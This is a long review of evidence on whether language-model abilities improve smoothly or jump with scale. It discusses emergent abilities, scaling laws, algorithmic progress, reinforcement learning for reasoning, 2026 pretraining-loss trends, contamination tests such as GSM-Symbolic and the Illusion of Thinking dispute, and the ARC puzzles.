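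"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability with scale come from the way answers are scored. In GPT-3 models of several sizes, the jump in arithmetic became a smooth improvement when the researchers counted the wrong digits in the same answers instead of marking each answer right or wrong. They also set the models many more problems and found that the small ones had been scoring slightly above chance all along, which a short test could not detect. In BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which give full credit or none. The researchers also produced jumps in networks that process images, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a suitably harsh score.

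The same arithmetic applies to long tasks. If a task has 100 steps that must all succeed, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about one attempt in 38,000. At 99% reliability it will finish about 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes would do much better. Still, the example suggests that Ngo's imagined AI scientist might work well for hours but fail over a month because it has a small chance of error at every step, rather than because its patterns are shallow or it lacks a skill.

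A sudden rise in the number of tasks a model completes is therefore weak evidence that its learned algorithm has changed suddenly. The rise still matters in practice, because a sum with four of its five digits correct is of little use. Gradual progress could also surprise people who track only completed tasks.

### Jumps that remain

Scoring does not explain everything. Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved in small models whose answers were still close to random. They objected that many emergent tasks only require choosing among a few options, so errors cannot accumulate over a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that a multiple-choice score is also all or nothing. When they looked at the probabilities that LaMDA, a Google model, assigned to each option, the jumps in its performance disappeared.

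But this remedy doesn't always work. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that the probability models gave to the right answers in MMLU and a similar test began to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level, just as accuracy did. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists a few tasks, including modular arithmetic and converting phonetic symbols, that still show a sharp jump when models get partial credit.

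*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports a result that is harder to attribute to the scoring method. The researchers trained small networks on addition, varying only the random numbers that training starts from, and tested them on sums of a different length from those in training. The networks fell into two separate groups, even under a continuous measure of error. This suggests that some had learned a rule that carries over to other lengths and the rest had not. If so, average performance across many such networks could rise smoothly with scale even though each network either has the rule or lacks it.

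Lu and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), attribute the supposed new abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from the examples in the prompt. This would account for many surprises that had seemed separate. But learning from examples would still need an explanation, and it is the ability that made GPT-3 interesting to Ngo and Yudkowsky.

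### Whether the scaling hypothesis is falsifiable

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) separate two claims about scale. The weak scaling hypothesis is that loss falls as a power law as computation grows. This is easy to test, because it would be false if the curve flattened out, but they consider it uninteresting unless a lower loss brings new abilities. The strong scaling hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. They argue that nothing could refute this, because its supporters don't state which abilities will appear or when, and if one fails to appear, they can always reply that the next model will have it.

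In Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's account, the two are connected by a "compression hypothesis", the idea that networks predict better by learning to simulate whatever produced the data. This is close to Ngo's argument about world-models. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin accept the Othello experiments as some evidence for the hypothesis but think it remains largely untested. They also doubt that tests designed for humans measure the same thing in machines. People who do well on one part of an IQ test tend to do well on the others, which is why psychologists think the parts measure something in common. They cite an analysis in which language models' results lacked this correlation, so an IQ score for a model may mean very little. They recommend that researchers publish their predictions before an experiment and use several kinds of score.

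Their argument is right about the strong hypothesis as they define it, but it depends largely on that definition, which requires the new abilities to be unpredictable. A weaker claim would be that particular abilities improve in a regular way as loss falls. Ngo's view is of this kind because it implies gradual improvement. But it shares the strong hypothesis's other weakness, since Ngo didn't name any abilities or levels of loss either.

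Researchers have since tried to make such forecasts, with mixed results. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores followed a simple function of the loss in only 18 (39%). In the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse with scale, rose and fell, or jumped. Some of this irregularity came from the experiments. One reading comprehension test showed no trend across models with similar losses, but a clearer trend across models with a wider range of losses. The 39% figure is therefore better evidence of how well people could forecast performance in 2025 than of how regularly abilities change with scale.

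The order in which abilities appear seems to be more regular. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed models with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters through pretraining and tested them on 91 simple tasks. The models reached a fixed level of accuracy on the tasks in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. Copying came first, then simple changes to words, then finding facts in a passage, and later logic and arithmetic with several steps. Tasks that combine two skills, such as turning "run" into "running" and then putting it in capitals, mostly came after the separate skills. This fits the continuity view, which implies that networks build new abilities out of old ones.

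Liu and colleagues also reconstructed the learning curve of a combined task without using the model's scores on it, and explained 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. The method used the model's scores on other tasks at each point in training, along with a description of the combined task drawn from cases that the model had answered correctly. So it can fill in missing scores for a model that already has the ability, but developers can't use it to predict what a larger model will be able to do.

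Critics complain that supporters of scaling do not specify which abilities will appear. This has become less true for simple tasks, where researchers can now predict a rough order. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on a finding that models with the same pretraining data and the same loss have the same abilities, but they add that those abilities are often hard to predict. The complaint still holds for the abilities that Ngo and Yudkowsky cared about, and nobody has a formula for the loss at which a model can do original science.

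### Smooth scores and learned algorithms

Scaling laws for loss do little to distinguish Ngo's view from the sharp-transition view. Yudkowsky agreed that networks capture more and more patterns, so a smoothly falling loss is likely under both views, and about equally so.

Scores on tasks are more informative, because the sharp-transition view implies that a system becomes reliable in many new domains over a small increase in scale. The jumps that Wei and colleagues collected do not fit this pattern, even if all of them are real, because each occurred in a narrow task and the amounts of training computation at which they occurred differed by a factor of more than a hundred. Several abilities seemed to arrive together in GPT-3, partly because OpenAI trained no version between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so all the abilities that developed in that range appear to arrive at once. This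 evidence favours the continuity view only modestly, because a supporter of the sharp-transition view can say that the real transition had not yet happened.

These curves are evidence that measured performance changes continuously, but they don't establish that the learned algorithms changed just as gradually. The addition network's score jumped even though its rule had formed slowly, and a large model's smooth average score could hide many sudden changes. Most of the tests also consist of exam questions, short puzzles and arithmetic, which resemble much of the text on the internet. A model could improve steadily on them by storing more patterns, as Yudkowsky expected, without improving on problems unlike those in its training data.

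## How much of the progress came from new methods

Scaling curves mostly compare networks that differ in size but share a training method. The best systems of 2026 differ from GPT-3 in both. Yudkowsky suspected in 2021 that "Stack More Layers" alone would not yield a GPT-6 that was a true AGI (artificial general intelligence), and he had other ideas about how one might get there. OpenAI now has models called GPT-6, but it has also changed how it trains models, so they can't be used to test his suspicion. The record can show how much of the progress depended on such changes, and whether any of them looks like a break from earlier methods.

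### The bitter lesson

People who credit scale for the success of AI often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton concluded from 70 years of research that general methods that use computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". He attributed this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers tend to work as if their computers will stay the same, so they build human knowledge into their methods to get ahead, and a few years later a simpler method on a faster machine outperforms theirs.

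Chess was one of Sutton's examples. The program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to build an understanding of the game into their programs. Sutton called them poor losers and said they complained that brute force was not a general strategy.

The search methods that worked for chess failed at Go for nearly twenty more years. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position and a Go player about 250, so looking four moves ahead means considering about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Chess programmers could also write a passable rule for judging a position, starting from the value of the pieces, but nobody managed this for Go. AlphaGo succeeded in 2016 because its neural networks had learned from games which moves were promising and who was winning, and this guided its search.

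AlphaGo still fits the bitter lesson because it used both "search and learning", which is Nielsen's summary of the methods that Sutton thought would keep winning. But the lesson has little bearing on the scaling-suffices claim, because it is a recommendation to use a broad family of methods, and researchers had to invent a new member of that family before more computation helped much with Go.

People also disagree about how abrupt that step was. In a September 2021 conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said Yudkowsky seemed to overestimate the jump. He asked whether the arrival of neural networks would even be noticeable on a graph of chess programs' strength over time.

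### Transformers, and the attempt to divide the credit

Before 2017, most neural language models were recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size summary of everything it has read so far. Details from early in a passage tend to fade from the summary, and training is slow because each step has to wait for the one before. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, which lets the calculation for each token draw directly on any earlier token and can process a whole training passage at once.

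In their 2020 study of scaling, Kaplan and colleagues compared recurrent networks with transformers. The recurrent networks predicted tokens early in a passage as well as the transformers did, but predicted later tokens less well. This supports the precedent Yudkowsky cited to Ngo, that older architectures learned shallower patterns and then struggled with deeper ones.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how much new methods had contributed. They gathered over 200 results on standard text-prediction tests from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which a better algorithm acts like extra computation. They estimated that better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a given loss about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen, but that growth in computation contributed more to the overall improvement.

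In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions responsible for this progress. The earlier estimate implied that algorithms had become about 22,000 times more efficient over the period. By removing important innovations from small networks, the researchers could account for a factor of less than 10, and they found a further factor of less than 10 in the published literature. They then trained recurrent networks and transformers at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating this to the largest models brought the total they could explain to a factor of 6,930, most of it from the switch to transformers.

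Invented numbers show how an advantage can grow with scale. Suppose a recurrent network needs C^1.2 units of computation to match a transformer trained with C units. At 100,000 units, the transformer is 10 times as efficient. At 10 billion units, it is 100 times as efficient, even though its design hasn't changed. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a similar made-up example for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. It might save about 10% of the computation in a small training run and make a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient.

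If most of the gain came from combining new methods with more computing power, it doesn't make sense to ask what percentage belongs to algorithms. The transformer would have been a modest improvement without large computers, and large computers would have achieved far less with recurrent networks. This is a problem for the claim that scaling suffices, because scaling up the methods of 2012 would have been prohibitively expensive. But it also suggests that most of the gain from new methods depended on the transformer, which was already three years old when GPT-3 came out.

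### How a model learns to reason before it answers

A transformer does a fixed amount of calculation for each token. If it has to give the product of two six-digit numbers immediately, it must do nearly all the work in a single pass through its layers. Writing out the partial products first gives it a new pass for every token and lets it read back its intermediate results. Some of GPT-3's trouble with long multiplication may have come from having to answer immediately. But smaller language models gained little when researchers asked them to show their working, because they first had to learn to use the written steps.

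OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was trained to do this. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) reports results on the AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. GPT-4o, an ordinary chatbot model, solved 12% of the problems, and o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each. When o1 made 64 attempts and gave its most common answer, the score was 83%. o1's performance improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to reason at run time. OpenAI didn't publish the training method.

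The Chinese company DeepSeek published a training method in *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, the company applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained transformer without first training it on examples of good reasoning. The model makes several attempts at a problem whose answer is known. A program rewards each attempt by checking the final answer or, for coding tasks, running the code. Each attempt's score is the difference between its reward and the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Gradient descent then makes the tokens in above-average attempts more probable and those in below-average attempts less probable.

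For instance, if 4 of 16 attempts are right, and a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Nobody marks the individual steps. Over thousands of problems, steps that tend to lead to right answers become more common and useless ones rarer. R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Its answers also grew much longer, and it began to check its own work, though DeepSeek had rewarded only the correct answer and a required format.

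Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that most of the recent gains did not come from companies paying for longer, more expensive reasoning. Falling prices also support this view. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found across five benchmarks that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, so a result that needs expensive reasoning one year is usually cheap soon afterwards.

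### Whether reinforcement learning adds anything new

If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they all get the same reward, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This kind of reinforcement learning needs occasional successes, so it might only make a model more reliable at reasoning it had already learned from text.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models before and after reinforcement learning many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when the number of attempts was large, often in the hundreds. The training had made the models better at finding some solutions but had narrowed the range of solutions they tried.

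Many attempts can make a weak ability look strong. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Guessing also helps, since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked some of the solutions by hand and found valid reasoning among them, so guessing isn't the whole explanation. But *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. On that measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the AIME at every number of attempts tested.

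Researchers at Nvidia tried training for longer in *ProRL* (2025). They gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters more than 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some puzzles that the starting model never solved in any of its attempts, and it improved most where the starting model had been weakest. But the starting model had already learned from R1's written reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show what reinforcement learning can add to pretraining alone.

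The two sets of results are compatible. A short training run on familiar mathematics mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, while a long run on varied tasks can gradually teach it new skills, because success on easy problems makes an occasional success on harder ones more likely. The distinction matters less in practice, because a scientist with no answer key can't use a model that is right once in 256 attempts. Raising that to one in two is a large gain even if the model learned every step from text.

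The finding of Yue and colleagues is rather helpful to Ngo's argument. If reinforcement learning mainly draws out reasoning the model already has, then the model learned to reason in pretraining, as Ngo and Branwen thought it would. If reinforcement learning adds reasoning, that fits the mixture of training Ngo expected.

### More ability at the same loss

OpenAI and Anthropic published their pretraining losses in late 2026, which makes it possible to roughly separate the two stages of training. The losses in this table are OpenAI's own. The scores are from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures for the first four models. The exact losses and the last row come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

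| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI made larger but did not train to reason at length, gained 10 points over GPT-4o. So at that stage, training a model to reason at length added about twice as much as making it larger. About 45% of the total rise from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra had happened by o3. The rest came with a large fall in loss but also with more reinforcement learning, so 45% probably underestimates the share that came from outside pretraining. Ivanov's estimate for models with public parameters is similar, at about half.

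Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. Faisal reports that Kaplan concluded a model is usually at least as capable as you would expect from its loss, and may be much more capable.

Pretraining is still important. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes it as the source of a model's knowledge, which later training lets the model use, and Pachocki takes a similar view. This view seems right but incomplete, and it is hard to test because nobody has applied the same reinforcement learning to a network without pretraining and had it learn to do competition mathematics.

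The new method also brought faster progress rather than a sudden leap across the board. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, notes that progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed when reasoning models arrived, and was fairly steady before and after. On this account, the rate doubled once at each company, in 2024 for OpenAI and only in late 2025 for Anthropic, perhaps because Anthropic took up large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later.

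Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found a speed-up at about that time on most of its measures, but none on an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. A model gets five attempts at each task to submit working code, and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of work. If so, the gains from reinforcement learning were partly specific to the kinds of work it targeted, which fits Yudkowsky's picture of shallow patterns better than a general improvement in reasoning does.

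### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

Progress in pretraining itself then sped up. In an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the factor could be from four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

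Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown. If a company multiplies its computation by the same factor every year, the part of the loss that more computation can remove shrinks by the same fraction each year. A removable loss of 0.40 that shrinks by 10% a year falls by 0.040 in the first year, 0.036 in the second and 0.032 in the third. A steepening line therefore means that computation suddenly grew much faster or that the method improved.

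The recent fall in loss may be steep because it made up for slow progress earlier. On LessWrong, gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that came out around March 2026 as two years of research bearing fruit at once. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss fell by about 0.04 a year on average, a quarter of the recent rate.

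Anthropic's figures give this some support. Its loss, measured on different data and in different units, fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 in mid-2024, 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. An unreleased model from November reached 0.225. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the speed-up is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat.

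The measurement could also be wrong. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of held-out text. Starting with GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens, which may have hidden some earlier progress if the company didn't correct for it. That change came in 2024, though, so it can't by itself explain a fall that began in 2026.

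Oddly, broad measures of ability show no matching break. According to Techkoll, METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use extra reasoning tokens, and that OpenAI's models have relied on this and on lower loss in different proportions at different times. On this account, better use of reasoning kept scores rising when the loss was flat, and contributed less when the loss fell. This would also explain why progress looks smooth from outside, with one method taking over as another slows.

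Computation alone can't account for the progress. Faisal reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. That is at most about 300 times as many as GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23. Yudkowsky's hypothetical system with 300 trillion parameters would have needed about 1.8 × 10^28, at least 180 times as many as those Claude models. By improving the method, companies reached the abilities of 2026 with far less computation than he was imagining, so his doubt about the old method at that size remains untested.

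### Sutskever's case against scaling alone

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist when it built GPT-3, argued in late 2025 that scaling alone would no longer bring major advances. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he divided recent history into an age of research up to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. Pretraining with more computation and data had reliably improved results, so companies had little reason to look for new ideas. But the supply of text is finite, and he did not believe that a hundred times more scale would transform what models could do. He expected a return to research, now with very large computers.

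His deeper complaint was that models generalise much worse than people. They do brilliantly on tests but make baffling mistakes at work, such as fixing one bug but introducing another, then bringing back the first. He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorised every technique, but may well have a worse career than a gifted student who practised for 100. He suspected that companies had chosen their reinforcement learning tasks with the tests in mind.

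Pretraining kept improving the following year, which may have surprised people who had heard Sutskever say that its time was over. But the gains seem to have come largely from research, which partly supports his view. Kaplan says that better algorithms have mattered so much that training computation is now a poor guide to ability. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training computation instead of dates, which would show how much of the 2026 drop in losses came from research. OpenAI hasn't published that graph.

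### Whether any of these changes was the break

This evidence fits Sutton's lesson well, since transformers and reinforcement learning are both general methods that turn computation into ability. It fits much less well with the claim that existing methods needed only more computation and data. Someone who had only scaled up GPT-3 would have missed perhaps half of the later progress, and probably more. So Yudkowsky's suspicion about stacking layers looks sound, at least as practical advice.

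Reinforcement learning gives less support to the sharp-transition view. It is a new stage in the training algorithm, whereas that view requires an abrupt change in the algorithm the model learns, followed by reliable reasoning in many new fields. R1-Zero improved over thousands of steps while remaining a transformer with the same layout. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the reinforcement learning for MAI-Thinking-1 to give "sustained log-linear climbs", meaning that each doubling of the training adds about the same amount to the score. A doubling in the speed of progress on a broad index is a change in slope rather than a jump, and it came at different times for different companies.

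Ngo deserves some credit for expecting reinforcement learning to matter. But neither he nor Yudkowsky described the method that worked, in which a pretrained model is trained by trial and error on problems with checkable answers and learns to write out thousands of words of reasoning before answering.

That method works best where a program can check an answer in seconds. It has far fewer rewards to learn from in sciences where testing a hypothesis may take months of experiments, and Yudkowsky's strongest doubts were about those sciences.

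## Tests on problems that models have not seen

A model trained on much of the internet may score well on an exam because it has already seen the questions and their solutions, a problem that researchers call contamination. To test whether a model reasons, they need problems that it can't solve from memory.

Researchers can create unfamiliar problems by changing a familiar one so that the remembered answer becomes wrong but the method still works, or by inventing puzzles that resemble nothing on the internet. They can also make a puzzle progressively longer, since a rule still works at lengths beyond any memorised example. Another approach is to search the training data for the documents that influenced an answer.

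### Familiar problems with one change

The sum 27 + 18 is 45 in ordinary arithmetic but 46 in base 9, where one carries at nine instead of ten. The procedure is otherwise the one children learn, but nearly all the sums on the internet are in base 10. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested models on 11 tasks with altered rules, including addition in unusual bases. Other tasks were to work with "ThonPy", an invented programming language identical to Python except that it numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0, and to judge whether chess openings were legal after the knights and bishops had swapped places. The researchers also asked simple questions, such as which number comes next in base 9, to check that the models had understood each change.

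The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and Google's PaLM-2. On most tasks, they did better than chance under the altered rules but consistently and substantially worse than under the usual ones. A system that only memorised should have scored at chance under the altered rules, and one that relied only on a general method should have done about equally well on both versions, so the models seem to have used a mixture of the two. But a drop in performance shows that practice helps, which is also true of systems that reason. People would make more mistakes when adding in base 9 too, and we wouldn't conclude that they can't add.

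In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) made a similar test from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems. They turned 100 of its questions into templates and filled each one with 50 different combinations of names and numbers. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions, which suggests that some had seen the originals in training. But the difference was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models.

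The scores also varied between the 50 sets of new questions. Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, scored over 12 percentage points higher on its best set than on its worst. Mirzadeh and colleagues took such variation as a sign of fragile reasoning, but chance could account for all of it. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions will typically vary by about 4 points, and its best and worst scores across 50 sets will be about 18 points apart. The variation shows that the models were unreliable, which could be true whether or not they relied on memory.

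Adding an irrelevant remark to a question lowered accuracy far more. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and gave 185. On such questions, the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini fell by over 65%, and even that of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell significantly. Several models did no better when the researchers first showed them eight solved versions of the same question without the remark.

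This is better evidence for Yudkowsky's description of language models than the results from changing the numbers. School problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, so a model can learn to use every number it finds. That habit fails when the problems change slightly.

Researchers have also tested later models on problems generated anew for each test, so the models can't have memorised the answers. *BeyondBench* (2025) reports that GPT-5 solved 71.68% of its hardest group of problems, while most models with public parameters struggled to pass 60%. Models did much worse on larger problems. They solved 80% to 90% of Sudoku puzzles with four rows, but under 10% of the usual nine-row puzzles.

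### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), from another Apple team, tested how reasoning models perform as puzzles get larger. It used four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* disks, which is 31 moves for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

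The researchers compared versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without long reasoning. On the easiest puzzles, the versions without long reasoning did as well or better. On harder ones, reasoning helped, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to about zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, though they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt made almost no difference.

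Claude's performance also varied oddly between puzzles. It could make over 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Claude failed with three pairs, a version that takes only 11 crossings to solve. The researchers suspected that large examples of River Crossing are rare on the web and that the models had therefore seldom seen them in training.

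Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, found a serious mistake in the study by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple. They had marked models as failing River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. They removed these puzzles from a revised version of their paper.

Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of room to write their answers. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows 12 disks but not 13, and Apple dropped the sizes above 12. Lawsen acknowledged that the limit doesn't explain a collapse at eight disks, and suggested that models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have. But in Shojaee and colleagues' data, the first mistake with eight disks came at about move 40 of 255, so the models were making errors as well as cutting their answers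 short.

Finally, Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks. There were only a few attempts, and nearly all were correct. But this program appears in many textbooks and on many websites, so a model could have memorised it.

Two later experiments tested the explanation about length more directly. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, but it still had difficulty at about eight disks. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) let a model make single moves and see the result of each, but this did not delay the collapse.

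In River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. It also had little difficulty with a boat for two, a version Claude had failed with three pairs. It did worst with four and five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. So a puzzle's difficulty depends on how much searching it needs as well as on the length of its solution.

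### Small errors in long tasks

A sudden collapse doesn't have to mean that a model lacks the rule. In Raju and Netrapalli (2026), *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, the explanation is that a transformer attends to slightly the wrong information at each step, and that these small errors add up until one of them changes a token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a rate of noise *r* and the number of ways in which the output can plausibly go wrong. If there are two such ways, it simplifies to

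accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where *c* is the length of the task. With an invented noise rate of 1 in 10,000, and the number of moves as the length, it gives these results for the Tower of Hanoi:

| Disks | Moves | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | almost 100% |
| 6 | 63 | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 46% |
| 8 | 255 | 14% |
| 9 | 511 | 4% |

The model is the same at five disks and at nine, but its accuracy falls sharply because each extra disk doubles the length of the task. DeepSeek-R1's actual results were similar, with 18% accuracy at eight disks and a collapse at nine.

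Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well, but deviated systematically from them in some cases and failed completely in one.

The Apple paper still shows that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably follow a simple rule for more than about a hundred steps, even when they were given the rule. That was a weakness, especially for long tasks, but it doesn't establish that the models had no general method. Likewise, GPT-3's trouble with long multiplication, which Yudkowsky used in his argument, doesn't establish that GPT-3 had none. The limit also wasn't fixed. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded at a level of the Tower of Hanoi where every other model tested collapsed. All of the models still failed the hardest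 level of a puzzle about measuring water with jugs.

### Tracing answers to training documents

Researchers can also study which training documents influence a model's answers. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and Bae, 2024) estimates how strongly documents in a sample of 2.5 billion pretraining tokens influenced the answers of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. It compares factual questions with three kinds of simple mathematical problem.

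For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and each question depended on a mostly different set of documents. For the mathematical problems, the influential documents tended to show how to solve that kind of problem, for example with a formula or code. A document that helped with one problem usually had a similar influence on others of the same kind with different numbers.

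Ngo's argument would lead us to expect this, because the models had extracted a method from many examples and used it on new numbers. But the method was in the training data, so Yudkowsky could reply that the models had memorised procedures instead of answers, and would fail on problems for which nobody has written down a procedure. The study can't rule this out, since all its problems were of well-known kinds.

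Later experiments tested the effect of procedures by changing the training data. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models learned better from ordinary text, code and mathematics if they first trained on abstract data generated by simple algorithms. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that different kinds of procedural data improved different reasoning skills. So training on procedural data can help a network with tasks beyond the original one, though each kind of data had fairly specific benefits.

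### Chollet's definition and the ARC puzzles

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than how skilled it already is. By this standard, a program that mastered chess over millions of games may be less intelligent than a child who learns to play passably in an afternoon. The definition is useful for Ngo and Yudkowsky's disagreement because a memoriser can become good at almost anything with enough practice.

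Chollet designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to put this into practice. In each puzzle, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 cells by 30. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to fill every enclosed shape with yellow. Each puzzle has its own rule, and none requires language or specialist knowledge. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but combines several rules or steps. People need about five minutes for one of its puzzles, compared with 30 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-1.

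ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small video games on a grid of 64 cells by 64. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player must discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The score depends on how few actions a system takes compared with people, and thinking between actions is not counted.

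| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Winning competition entry | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Best competition entry | 53.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Winning competition entry | 24% |
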